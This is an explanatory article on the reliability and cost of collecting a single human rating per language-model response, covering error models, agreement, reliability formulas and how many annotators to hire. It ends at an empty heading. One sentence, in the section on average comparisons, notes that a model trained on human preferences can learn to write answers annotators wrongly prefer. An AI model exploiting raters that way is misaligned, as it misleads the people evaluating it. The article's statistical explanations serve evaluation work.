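# One human annotator per response: reliability and cost in evaluating language models

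## What it means to use one annotator per response

Human evaluation of a language model means paying people, called annotators, raters or labellers, to read and judge what the model writes. Teams rely on them to assess qualities that automatic tests capture poorly, such as whether an explanation is clear or advice is sensible. Reading is slow and annotators cost money, so many teams collect only one judgment of each response.

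A company runs a small study of that kind to learn whether its new system, B, answers customers better than its old system, A. The numbers in this example are invented, as are those in every later example that names no source. The company draws 200 prompts from its logs and runs both systems on each. Someone reads each pair of responses once and picks the better one. B wins 112 of the 200 comparisons, so its win rate, the share of comparisons in which the annotator prefers its response, is 56%.

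A reader cannot tell from the phrase "one annotator per response" how the company divided the work. It may have hired five annotators and randomly assigned 40 pairs to each, or it may have asked one product specialist to judge all 200.

An item is whatever an annotator judges at one time, either a single response or, as here, a pair of responses to the same prompt. A rating is one annotator's judgment of one item. In the company's study, the number of prompts, N, is 200, and the number of ratings per item, K, is 1 in both designs. The designs differ in R, the number of different annotators, which is 5 when the study pools one rating per response and 1 when it has a sole annotator.

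### How a pool and a sole annotator go wrong

Suppose four of the five annotators in the pool would each prefer B on 56% of such pairs, but the fifth dislikes long answers and would prefer B, which is wordy, on only 41%. If the five split the pairs equally, B's expected win rate is 53%. If the fifth annotator judges every pair, it falls to 41%, and the company keeps the system that most people like less. Adding more prompts would not help, because even 2,000 pairs would only measure this one person's preferences more precisely.

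Between-annotator variance is how much annotators differ in the average result each would give over all items. Using a pool of annotators reduces its effect on the overall result, while a sole annotator's bias affects that result in full.

The pool has a different weakness in that its ratings do not share a standard. If the company looks for a pattern in the 88 comparisons that B lost, it will see five people's ideas of a bad answer mixed together. It also cannot easily find out how different those ideas are, because the annotators read different pairs. If one annotator prefers B on 65% of her pairs and another on 47% of his, perhaps she drew the prompts that suit B. Even if all five had the same taste and judged 40 random pairs each, chance alone would typically put their highest and lowest rates of preferring B about 18 points apart.

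The harm an odd annotator does also depends on the task. In a score task, the annotator rates a response on a numeric scale. In a label task, the annotator puts it in a category, often by answering yes or no to a question such as "does this response invent a fact?". In a preference task, the annotator chooses between two responses. Many studies combine these tasks. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a model from the company Cohere, describes sessions in which annotators score each of two responses from 1 to 5 and can mark common failures. They then state a preference on a five-step scale with a tie in the middle.

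An annotator who takes a point off every response lowers both systems' scores but doesn't change preferences, because the same person reads both responses. A dislike of long answers, however, affects preferences as much as scores. When a pool of annotators shares a scoring task, harshness can look like a difference in quality if the harsh annotator happens to receive more of B's responses than A's. Giving all the responses to a prompt to the same person prevents this, and happens automatically when there is only one annotator. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) followed this rule in a comparison of translation systems by having one evaluator per source segment rate every system's translation of it.

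### Where the variation comes from

If the company ran the whole study again from the beginning, it would almost certainly not get 112 wins. Several things would have changed.

The result depends first on which prompts were drawn. B may be better at summaries than at arithmetic, so a sample heavy in arithmetic would lower its score. Whether this counts as error depends on the claim the company wants to make. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider population of similar questions. A company that cared only about these 200 prompts could ignore the variation from sampling them, but most companies also care how the model will perform for future customers.

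The company might also have hired other annotators. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied a public collection of 10,461 comparisons among six models, each rated by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. When the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the two groups still picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Most of these disagreements cancelled out in the averages. The ranking of the six models stayed the same, and switching from experts to crowdworkers changed their win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. A shift of that size would not erase B's lead at 56%, though it could erase a lead at 51%. These are differences between whole pools, and a single annotator can differ from the average considerably more than a pool does.

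Annotators also differ in how they read a particular item. One annotator programs for a living and spots the bug in B's code. Another misses it and likes B's clear comments. Neither is harsher than the other or generally fonder of A, and on the next pair, about mortgages, the second may catch an error that the first misses. Statisticians call this an interaction between annotator and item. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) rightly lists it separately from a rater's systematic bias, since an annotator who is generous poses a different problem from one who happens to know about mortgages.

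Annotators also disagree with themselves. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items in each of four language tasks, such as deciding whether a message is offensive, and label the same items again two weeks later. On average, the crowdworkers repeated their own answer 74.2% of the time, while two different crowdworkers gave the same answer 66.7% of the time. A good part of the apparent disagreement between people may therefore come from individuals answering inconsistently. Both figures would presumably be higher on ordinary items, because the researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

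Last, a model's answers to the same prompt can vary in quality, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. *An Assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.0 Responses to Scoliosis FAQs*, a small clinical study, collected one response from each model to each of ten patients' questions and warns that such single samples may not be typical of either model. The amount of randomness also differs by task. NIST describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models were fairly consistent from one attempt at a question to the next when the questions were about simple tables, and less consistent when they were about logical validity.

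Neither design lets the company measure all of this:

| Source of variation | One rating per response, pooled | Sole annotator | Data that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which prompts the team drew | Only in a lump with the last three rows | Only in a lump with the last three rows | Repeated responses and ratings on the same prompts |
| Which annotators it hired | Roughly, from the annotators' averages, if it dealt out items at random | Not at all | Several annotators on the same items |
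| How an annotator reads a particular item | Not separately | Not separately | A second annotator on the same items, plus some repeats |
| An annotator's inconsistency from day to day | Not separately | Not separately | The same annotator on the same items, later |
| Randomness in the model's output | Not separately | Not separately | Several responses to the same prompt |

A single rating per response can't separate the possible causes of a result. When B loses on prompt 17, perhaps the prompt suits A, or B had an unlucky draw, or the annotator knew the subject, or the rating was made late on a Friday. Researchers in language testing separate such effects with generalizability theory, which divides the variation in ratings among raters, tasks and occasions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) introduces it for studies that use language models as raters. But the method requires repeated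 measurements. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which applies it to benchmarks scored by a language model, says that a design with a single run "cannot compute its own noise floor". Everything in that study was scored three times.

The company can still work out a margin of error, because the spread of its 200 ratings reflects all the sources of variation combined. The usual calculation gives about 7 points either way, or 49% to 63%. If the product specialist did all the judging, the calculation would give the same 7 points, but the margin would apply only to the specialist's own preferences on more prompts like these, not to anyone else's.

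For the pool, the 7 points are closer to what the company wants, though probably somewhat too small, since 200 ratings from five people are not 200 independent opinions. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much this matters. They simulated comparisons between two models, one slightly worse than the other, using 350 conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value (the probability of so large a difference arising by chance) was 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for each item. It rose to 0.045, just under the customary threshold of 0.05, when the same raters carried their habits from item to item, as real raters do.

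### Agreement, reliability and validity

Inter-annotator agreement is how often different annotators give the same item the same rating, or how close their ratings are. The usual measures correct for chance agreement. They all require items with at least two ratings, which a study with K = 1 doesn't have. Jha had this problem with PRISM, a large public collection of conversations with language models. Each conversation has one participant, so no two people rate the same item and agreement is undefined.

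Agreement is evidence of reliability, which is whether repeating a measurement gives the same result. Validity is whether the measurement captures what the team set out to measure. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that annotation teams routinely treat reliability as a substitute for validity. Annotators can agree and all be wrong because they share a flawed assumption or interpret an ambiguous instruction the same way. Suppose the company's rubric asks which response is more accurate, and none of the five annotators has time to look anything up. They may all choose the response that sounds more confident, in which case they would agree perfectly but the study would have measured tone instead of accuracy.

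So a high agreement figure would not have settled whether the company's 56% means what it seems to mean, but the company would have learned from a low one that something was wrong. In the scoliosis study the raters' intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items, was 0.04. The authors could not tell how much of the disagreement came from the rubric and how much from surgeons expecting different things of a good answer, but they knew they had a problem. If one surgeon had scored everything, the paper would have reported averages with no sign of a problem.

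The cause of a disagreement between annotators is harder to find than the disagreement itself. Harvey and colleagues distinguish annotator error, ambiguous instructions, items with too little information to judge, questions that depend on personal values, and annotators who are poorly suited to the task. Each needs a different fix; retraining annotators, for example, does not improve a badly written rubric.

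A sole annotator can check one kind of reliability by rating some items again later. Few do. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers reporting such a check in an archive of more than 80,000 language-processing papers. One careful example is *Correction as Annotation* (2026), in which one person annotated the grammar of medieval Latin documents. The documents repeat stock phrases, so the author could compare decisions made weeks or months apart, and the part-of-speech labels matched 99.30% of the time. The author makes only modest claims about this figure. It shows that one person applied the scheme consistently, but not whether a second person would have applied it the same way, and stock phrases are the easiest text to label consistently.

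### The InstructGPT precedent

The best-known use of single ratings is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank several responses to the same prompt. They used the rankings to train a second model to predict which response a contractor would prefer, then tuned the language model to produce responses that the second model rated highly. The same team carried out the main evaluations, giving preferences, quality scores from 1 to 7, and yes-or-no labels for faults such as invented facts.

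The paper lists as a limitation that "most comparisons are only labeled by 1 contractor for cost reasons". This remark appears in a passage about data collection, so it is most safely read as describing the comparisons in general rather than the final evaluation in particular. The paper adds that several labels per example could have shown where contractors disagree.

Ouyang and colleagues did have enough overlap to measure agreement. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired without a screening test, did not produce any training data and agreed among themselves 77.3% of the time. The researchers call these rates quite high for such a complex task, and they may be, but at these rates a second contractor would have given a different answer on roughly one comparison in four.

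This did little harm to the paper's main result, because the gap between the systems was wide. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and the separate group favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate as the contractors whose preferences had trained it. The second group let the researchers check whether the result depended on which annotators they had hired, without having every comparison rated twice. The company with the 56% result has a much smaller gap and no second group.

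### Why teams choose one annotator

The main reason to use one annotator per response is cost, as it was for OpenAI. A second rating of a response takes as long as the first, and the same money could pay for a rating of a new response.

Expert annotators can be prohibitively expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for an oncologist's labelling, on tasks that sometimes take hours. Seven of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed said that cost and time kept them from using expert annotators regularly. Sometimes no second expert is available at any price. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which gives a procedure for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators, separately addresses the case of a team with one costly expert and no one else of the same standing.

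Speed is one reason to use a pool of annotators rather than a single person. Cohere built its own set of about 800 prompts partly because Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, can need thousands of votes to rate a new model reliably. According to *Command A*, an average of 65 annotators contribute to each run of Cohere's evaluation. The report does not give the number of ratings per pair, but if each pair were rated once, each person would rate about 12 pairs, while a sole annotator would have to rate all 800.

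Apart from scarcity, teams use a single annotator because they want a consistent reading of the rubric. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small so that they could talk with the contractors closely and often, and a team of one is the extreme case. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that one person is more consistent. It had professional translators score translations from 0 to 100, with some translations appearing twice. In a small trial of the standard method, two scores by the same translator differed by 5.9 points on average, and scores by two different translators by 15.9. In a larger trial with a revised method and other translators, the figures were 9.7 and 20.0. The repeats came within the same campaign, and the translators could go back to earlier screens, so memory may have made them look more consistent than they were, but the gap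 is still large. A product specialist who judges all 200 pairs will probably apply the rubric more evenly than five annotators would, but will also repeat any early misreading, such as taking "helpful" to mean "thorough", across the whole set.

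## Which conclusions a single rating can support

The company collected 200 single ratings to choose between A and B, and they are good evidence for that choice. They are much weaker evidence for the other uses people will have for them. A safety officer wants to know how often B gives harmful advice, an engineer wants to study the comparisons that B lost, and a manager wants to know whether customers agree on what a good answer is. Collecting more single ratings doesn't always help with these.

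### Which system is better on average

Imagine that one response in every pair really is better, and that an annotator picks the wrong one with probability e. Mistakes on different pairs are independent, and e is the same whichever system wrote the better response. If B is better on a share p of the pairs, annotators will pick it on 1 − e of those and, by mistake, on a share e of the others. B's expected win rate is then

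(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

and its margin over 50% is (1 − 2e) times the real margin. Mistakes pull the win rate towards 50%, but they don't push it past 50% as long as annotators are right more often than wrong. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, derive the same shrinkage for a related problem, in which a team compares two classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) using labels that are sometimes wrong.

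The company can work out its annotators' error rate, e, from how often they agree. Two annotators who err independently agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate, a, is (1 − e)² + e². Rearranging gives (1 − 2e)² = 2a − 1. At 72% agreement, close to the rate among OpenAI's contractors, e is about 0.17 and the measured margin is about two-thirds of the real one. If the company's annotators are similar, a win rate of 56% means that B is better on about 59% of pairs.

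A smaller margin is harder to tell from chance. The number of items a study needs grows with the inverse square of the margin, so annotator errors multiply this number by 1/(1 − 2e)², or 1/(2a − 1), where e is each annotator's error rate and a is the rate at which two annotators agree. At 72% agreement the factor is about 2.3, so the company's 200 ratings are about as informative as 88 error-free ones.

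| Agreement between two annotators | Implied error rate, e | Expected win rate if B is better on 59% of pairs | Items needed, relative to error-free ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05 | 58% | 1.25 times |
| 80% | 0.11 | 57% | 1.7 times |
| 72% | 0.17 | 56% | 2.3 times |
| 60% | 0.28 | 54% | 5 times |
| 55% | 0.34 | 53% | 10 times |

Converting 56% into 59% makes B's advantage look larger but doesn't strengthen the company's case, because the margin of error grows by the same factor, from about 7 points to about 10.

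It is also debatable whether the annotators who went against B were wrong. Dorner and Hardt treat a label as correct if most of the annotator population would give it. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) instead defines the win rate as the probability that a randomly chosen evaluator prefers one model's response. Under that definition, an annotator with unusual taste is not making a mistake, and the 56% figure needs no correction. Both figures can be correct, because a random customer might prefer B's response 56% of the time while most customers prefer it on 59% of prompts. The company would choose B either way, but it should say which figure it is reporting.

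The model makes convenient but unrealistic assumptions. For InstructGPT, for example, the contractors' agreement rate of 72.6% implies that e is about 0.16, so the expected win rate could not exceed 84%, even for a system whose response was better every time. Yet labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Presumably they made fewer mistakes on those comparisons than their overall agreement rate implies, because the difference between the two systems was easy to see.

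Error rates vary from pair to pair. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), which studies how noisy preferences affect training, includes a simulation that reverses close calls more often than clear ones, on the grounds that people disagree more about ambiguous pairs. Suppose half the pairs in a study are easy, with an error rate of 2%, and half are hard, with an error rate of 40%, and B has the same real advantage in both halves. Annotators would agree 74% of the time, so 1/(2a − 1) would suggest that the study needs 2.1 times as many items as one with error-free ratings, but it would actually need 3.0 times as many. Agreement depends on the average of (1 − 2e)², while the number of items needed depends on the square of the average of (1 − 2e), which is never larger. When difficulty varies in this way, the company should therefore treat 1/(2a − 1) as a minimum.

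The problem is worse if annotators' mistakes favour one system. B might be better at getting difficult facts right, which annotators often fail to notice, while A has a friendly tone that is easy to notice. B is still better on 59% of pairs, but annotators recognise B's better responses only 70% of the time, compared with 90% for A's. B's expected win rate is then 45%, and a larger study would only make the company more confident in the wrong choice.

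Dorner and Hardt prove that this reversal cannot happen in their setting if labels are at least as accurate on items that only the better classifier gets right as on items that only the worse one gets right. They expect this condition to hold in most cases, since items the better classifier gets wrong tend to be hard for annotators too. That expectation is less safe for language models, because developers often train them on human preferences, and a model can learn from this to write answers that annotators wrongly prefer.

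The formula also misses mistakes that annotators share. If a confident tone misleads all five every time, the formula gives e = 0. The (1 − 2e) model describes slips and scattered differences of opinion, so it suits a varied pool much better than a single annotator, whose mistakes may mostly go in the same direction.

### How often a behaviour occurs

Annotators' mistakes partly cancel out when a company compares two systems, because they affect both, but not when it measures how often a single system does something. Dorner and Hardt recommend one label per item except in studies where a precise error rate matters more than a ranking.

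The safety officer gives 1,000 of B's responses to an annotator, who marks each one as harmful or harmless. The annotator's sensitivity, the share of harmful responses that she marks as harmful, is 0.90. Her specificity, the share of harmless responses that she marks as harmless, is 0.95. Only 20 of the responses (2%) are actually harmful. She marks 18 of them as harmful, but also 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so she reports 67 harmful responses, or 6.7%.

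The estimate of around 6.7% is more than three times the true rate, although the annotator is good at her job. Rating more responses does not correct this, because the estimate stays around 6.7% while the margin of error shrinks from about 1.5 points either way with 1,000 responses to about 0.5 points with 10,000. The larger study measures more precisely how often this annotator flags a response, but the officer wanted to know the true rate.

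Estimates are most distorted for rare behaviours, because far more responses can produce a false alarm than a miss. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows where the bias changes direction. The paper covers language-model judges and takes human labels as the truth, but the algebra is the same when the imperfect judge is a person. For this annotator, the bias changes direction at a frequency of one-third. She overstates the frequency of rarer behaviours and understates that of more common ones, so a behaviour that occurs in 60% of responses would come out at 56%.

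If the officer knows the annotator's error rates, she can undo the bias. The observed rate is sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate), and, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out in a few lines, solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Here it gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, which matches the true rate of 2%.

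But the officer has to know the error rates very accurately. If she believes the specificity is 0.94 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate falls to 0.8%. At 0.96 it rises to 3.1%, and at 0.93 it is negative.

She can't get these error rates from the single ratings. She needs responses whose true status somebody has established by a better method, such as a panel of experts who discuss each case, and she needs many of them. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses of known status, the variance formula from Lee and colleagues implies a margin of about 5 percentage points either way on the corrected 2%, mostly because the specificity is uncertain. Lee and colleagues suggest running a small pilot to find out which kind of response contributes more uncertainty, then spending more of the checking budget on that kind. In this case the officer should check more harmless responses, even though she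 is worried about the harmful ones.

A single rating per response may still support a comparison between two systems when the annotator's errors distort each system's reported rate. If the annotator has the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems, the difference between the reported rates is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), known as Youden's J. For example, an annotator with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would report true rates of 2% for B and 4% for A as 6.7% and 8.4%. Both reported rates are much too high, but their order is correct, and the gap of 1.7 points is close to the true gap of 2. The factor (1 − 2e) in a preference study is Youden's J when sensitivity and specificity both equal 1 − e.

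This works only if the annotator has the same error rates on both systems. Suppose 2% of each system's responses are harmful and she catches 90% of them, but B discusses risks at greater length, and she wrongly flags 10% of its harmless responses against 5% of A's. She then flags 11.6% of B's responses and 6.7% of A's. Correcting both figures with the error rates measured on A widens this false gap from 4.9 points to 5.8, because the correction divides it by 0.85.

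Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this among language-model judges marking answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, which is barely better than guessing. On these questions, a correction that used the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system before trusting a shared correction. This is sensible, but it loses much of the saving from sharing one.

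### How good a particular response is

A large sample reduces the effect of rating errors on the averages the company compares, but it doesn't make any single rating more reliable. Suppose the engineer reviews the 88 comparisons that B lost. If e is 0.17, B's response was actually better in about 20 of them, and she can't tell which. A colleague who reviews the 67 responses rated harmful has a harder time, since 49 of them are harmless.

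For numerical scores, researchers usually express this problem as the reliability of a single rating, measured by the intraclass correlation. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of semantic representations that draws on human ratings, gives it an intuitive meaning, as the correlation one would expect between the scores of two single raters. If the reliability of one rating is ρ₁, the reliability of the average of k ratings is

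ρₖ = k × ρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ₁)

The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910, gives the reliability of an average of k ratings from the reliability of a single rating. Averaging divides the variance of the noise by k and leaves the real differences between items unchanged. *PainterBench* (2026), a drawing benchmark for language models, applies the formula to a public collection of human creativity ratings for 11,075 drawings. A single rating had a reliability of 0.39, and the average of eight ratings had a reliability of 0.84.

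Studies that average their ratings often report only the reliability of the average. A reader who wants to know what one annotator would have been worth can run the formula backwards:

ρ₁ = ρₖ / (k − (k − 1) × ρₖ)

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had five graduate students rate 200 short literary texts in Persian, half written by people and half by GPT-3.5-turbo. The students were native speakers, attended a session to align their standards, and scored six qualities from 1 to 3. For overall creativity, the average of the five ratings had a reliability of 0.489, which implies about 0.16 for a single rating. The implied single-rating values for the other qualities ranged from 0.12 for originality to 0.20 for elaboration (the amount of developed detail).

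A reliability of 0.16 is very low. If the average text scores 2 and a student gives one text a 3, the best estimate of that text's average score across the whole population of raters is only about 2.16. Even a perfect measure of each text's creativity would correlate with one student's ratings at only about 0.40, the square root of 0.16. Haste may have lowered the reliability, as each student spent about two hours on all 200 texts, or roughly 36 seconds per text for six scores. The three-point scale probably lowered it too.

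The conversion assumes that raters are interchangeable. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) notes that this is only approximately true of its five language-model judges, which come from different providers, and treats the projected reliability as an upper bound. Similarly, the figure of 0.16 for the Persian students describes a typical student. The best students may have been considerably more reliable, but a team that hires one annotator doesn't know whether it has hired one of them.

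Creativity is unusually hard to rate, so conversations with a practical purpose might be a fairer test. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) used 200 written conversations in which one person recommended films to another. They recruited 124 crowdworkers, removed seven for failing quality checks, and collected 1,053 annotations, four to eight for each conversation. The crowdworkers imagined themselves as the person looking for a film and rated 18 qualities on a five-point scale.

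The reliability of a single annotator ranged from 0.12, for how human the recommender seemed, to 0.30, for accuracy and satisfaction. With about five annotators per conversation, the range was 0.41 to 0.69. Müller and colleagues also report that a simpler statistical model gave a single-annotator reliability of zero for 17 of the 18 qualities, which they attribute to some annotators being stricter than others. That is hard to accept because the figures of 0.12 to 0.30 already include differences in strictness as noise. A problem in fitting the simpler model seems more likely, especially since a separate measure of agreement gave values of 0.14 to 0.28.

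Asking the same person more questions would not have made up for the missing annotators. Ratings of satisfaction, trust and usefulness, among others, rose and fell together, which Müller and colleagues interpret as a halo effect, where an annotator who likes a conversation rates it higher on nearly everything. Eighteen scores from one person therefore provide much less evidence about the conversation than eighteen independent scores would.

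Individual ratings are more reliable on some tasks. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people rated a language model's interpretations of what speakers had said, and the reliability of individual ratings was between 0.49 and 0.55. These values come from a version of the intraclass correlation that ignores differences in how strict raters are, so they are somewhat inflated compared with the other figures.

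Expertise does not guarantee higher reliability either. Ispir, Aslan and Akay (2026), in *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses*, had three dentists rate 132 chatbot answers to patients' questions. Even the average of the three dentists' ratings had poor reliability for clinical accuracy and overall quality. If "poor" has its usual meaning of below 0.50, a single dentist's reliability was below 0.25. The dentists may still have rated carefully, because reliability is also low when most of the answers are about equally good.

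Ispir and colleagues found statistically significant differences among the four chatbots on every quality that the dentists rated. The panel could tell the chatbots apart over 33 questions, at least by its own standards, even though its scores were little use for judging any one answer. Müller and colleagues advise researchers to avoid relying on single-annotator scores. That is good advice for judging whether a particular conversation went well, but it's too strict when the goal is only to compare the averages of two systems.

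Sometimes a team has to decide something about each response, such as whether to block it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues simulated such decisions in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), for tasks on which reasonable people differ. They found that decisions based on one rating disagreed with those of the whole rater population on 30% of items.

### How far people differ about it

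The manager's question is the one that single ratings are least able to answer. Say that a pool of annotators reads 100 of B's jokes, one annotator per joke, and each says whether the joke is offensive. Thirty answers are yes. At least four quite different situations would produce that result on average:

| What is actually true | Expected "yes" answers out of 100 | How often two annotators would agree | How often one annotator would repeat an answer |
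|---|---|---|---|
| Every joke offends 30% of people | 30 | 58% | 100% |
| 30 jokes offend everyone and 70 offend nobody | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| 25 jokes offend everyone and 75 offend nobody, but annotators slip 10% of the time | 30 | 82% | 82% |
| No joke offends anybody, but annotators slip 30% of the time | 30 | 58% | 58% |

If the company draws the jokes at random and assigns them to annotators at random, the single ratings look the same in all four cases, because each has a 0.30 probability of being a yes. Rating a thousand more jokes would make the 30% estimate more precise, but wouldn't help the company tell which case it is in. When one annotator calls a particular joke offensive, the company can't tell whether the joke divides people or the annotator misread it.

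A second annotator for each joke would separate most of these cases, but two annotators would agree 58% of the time both when every joke is contested and when the annotators are very careless. Having the same people judge the same jokes again later would distinguish those two cases, because only people with settled opinions reliably give the same answers. In practice, differences of opinion and carelessness occur together, as they did among the crowdworkers who relabelled items after two weeks.

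Guerdan and colleagues identify a further source of variation, forced choice, which they separate from real differences in interpretation and plain mistakes. It arises when an annotator thinks both "yes" and "no" are reasonable but has to pick one. That annotator might lean towards "no" out of habit, which would make the jokes look less controversial than they are. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if annotators make no mistakes, their picks alone do not determine how many of them found both answers reasonable. The company can fix this at no cost by adding a "maybe" option and telling annotators to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable.

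A statistical model can sometimes substitute for the missing ratings. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses the same equation as the comparison model above, with e as the rate at which recorded preferences are reversed. It fits a score that predicts which option should win, then estimates e on held-out comparisons. To test the method, the researchers deliberately reversed up to 20% of the labels and gave the estimator only the corrupted set. A team with single ratings could try something similar, but the estimate would depend on the model. If people disagree about a joke for reasons the model leaves out, their opinions will look like errors.

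Single ratings can support a more modest claim about differences between groups. Suppose the company randomly assigns each joke to one annotator, either under 40 or over 40. If the younger group calls 20% of its jokes offensive and the older group 40%, the company has evidence that the groups differ on average, provided each group has enough people. It still won't know which jokes the groups would rate differently. If one annotator rates all the jokes, the company can't make this comparison.

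## Choosing how many annotators to use

The company still has to decide whether its product specialist should judge all 200 pairs or several people should divide them. Both plans require 200 ratings, but they don't give equally precise answers, because extra prompts and extra annotators reduce different parts of the error.

### The variance of a comparison

Suppose that each annotator scores both responses to a prompt from 1 to 5, and that a rating is B's score minus A's. Each rating is then the sum of four parts:

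rating = average difference + prompt effect + annotator's leaning + remainder

The company wants to know the average difference over all prompts and annotators. The prompt effect is how much better or worse than usual B does on this prompt, as judged by the average annotator. The leaning is how much more or less this annotator favours B than the average annotator does across all prompts. The remainder covers everything else, such as the annotator's reading of this particular pair and plain inconsistency. General harshness does not appear because the subtraction removes it.

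Call the variances of the prompt effects, leanings and remainders s_I², s_R² and s_E². The study's result is the average of all its ratings, and averaging n independent quantities divides their variance by n. If R annotators do equal shares of the work, the result averages over N prompt effects, R leanings and NK remainders, so its variance is

V = s_I²/N + s_R²/R + s_E²/(NK)

and its standard error is the square root of V. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, derive formulas of the same form for psychology experiments, where participants respond to faces or words instead of prompts.

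Suppose s_I² = 0.64, s_R² = 0.04 and s_E² = 1.0, so that annotators' leanings have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points on the five-point scale. With 200 prompts, one rating each and ten annotators, V is 0.0032 + 0.0040 + 0.0050 = 0.0122, and the standard error is 0.110. If one annotator gives all 200 ratings, the middle term is 0.0400, V is 0.0482, and the standard error doubles to 0.220, although the company pays for the same number of ratings.

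With a single annotator, adding prompts does little to improve the estimate, because s_R²/R stays at 0.04 whatever N is. Going from 200 prompts to 2,000 lowers the standard error only from 0.220 to 0.202. Splitting the 200 prompts between two annotators lowers it from 0.220 to 0.168.

An analyst who has only the specialist's ratings can't detect this problem. The specialist's leaning is the same in every rating, so it moves the average without adding to the spread, and the usual calculation gives a standard error of 0.091. The analyst would find a significant difference at the 5% level whenever the average is more than 0.18 points from zero. If annotators in general like A and B equally, the specialist's average will be that far from zero about 42% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, this false-positive rate rises to 78%, because adding prompts lowers the threshold but doesn't reduce the leaning.

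| Annotators | Prompts per annotator | Standard error | False positives at the 5% level if the analyst ignores annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.220 | 42% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.168 | 29% |
| 5 | 40 | 0.127 | 16% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.110 | 10% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.101 | 8% |
| 50 | 4 | 0.095 | 6% |

Most of the gain from adding annotators comes from the first few. With about five, their leanings contribute as much to V as everything else combined, and with 20 they increase the standard error by only about a tenth. But the right number depends on the number of prompts. In a study of 2,000 prompts, the other two terms are a tenth as large, and the leanings of 20 annotators would account for about 70% of V. A team that enlarges a study should therefore hire more annotators as well as give the existing ones more to read.

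The same reasoning applies to preferences. In the company's first study, B had a win rate of 56%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. If individual annotators' rates of preferring B have a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin of error grows to about 8 points with five annotators and 12 with one.

### Whose preferences the result describes

The middle term belongs in the formula only if the company wants its claim to cover people other than its annotators. Statisticians call annotators a fixed factor when the claim covers just those individuals, and a random factor when they stand for a larger population. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* applies this distinction to a panel of three language models used as raters. Treating the panel as fixed gives higher reliability figures, but those figures apply only to that panel's judgments. The tutorial recommends that researchers state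 which claim they are making.

If the specialist rates B 0.3 points higher than A on average, the company can say that its specialist prefers B on prompts like these, with a margin of 0.18 points. For the claim that qualified annotators in general prefer B, the margin is 0.43, so the result is compatible with a small preference for A. The second margin also depends on an assumed value of s_R², since one person's ratings can't be used to estimate how much people differ.

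Sometimes a claim about one person's preferences is all a team needs. If the head of customer service has to approve every change to the system, the company may only want to know which version that person would approve. More often, a team reports one person's preferences as though they applied to everyone.

For the wider claim, having few annotators also limits a study's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference. Judd and colleagues show that when each participant responds to a separate set of items, power generally levels off below 100% as researchers add items but not participants. In the worked example, suppose B really is better by 0.2 points and the analyst knows the variances and uses the correct standard error. With one annotator, the chance of a significant result is then at most 17%, even with unlimited prompts. With ten annotators, the limit is about 88%.

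Making annotators more alike, by selecting similar people or training them to apply the rubric identically, also shrinks the middle term. Judd and colleagues note that choosing a more uniform group increases power but narrows the population to which the result applies. The company may want a uniform group when checking whether a response follows its policy. But if the goal is to learn which answer customers like, training can remove differences in taste that the study should account for.

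### How much annotators matter in practice

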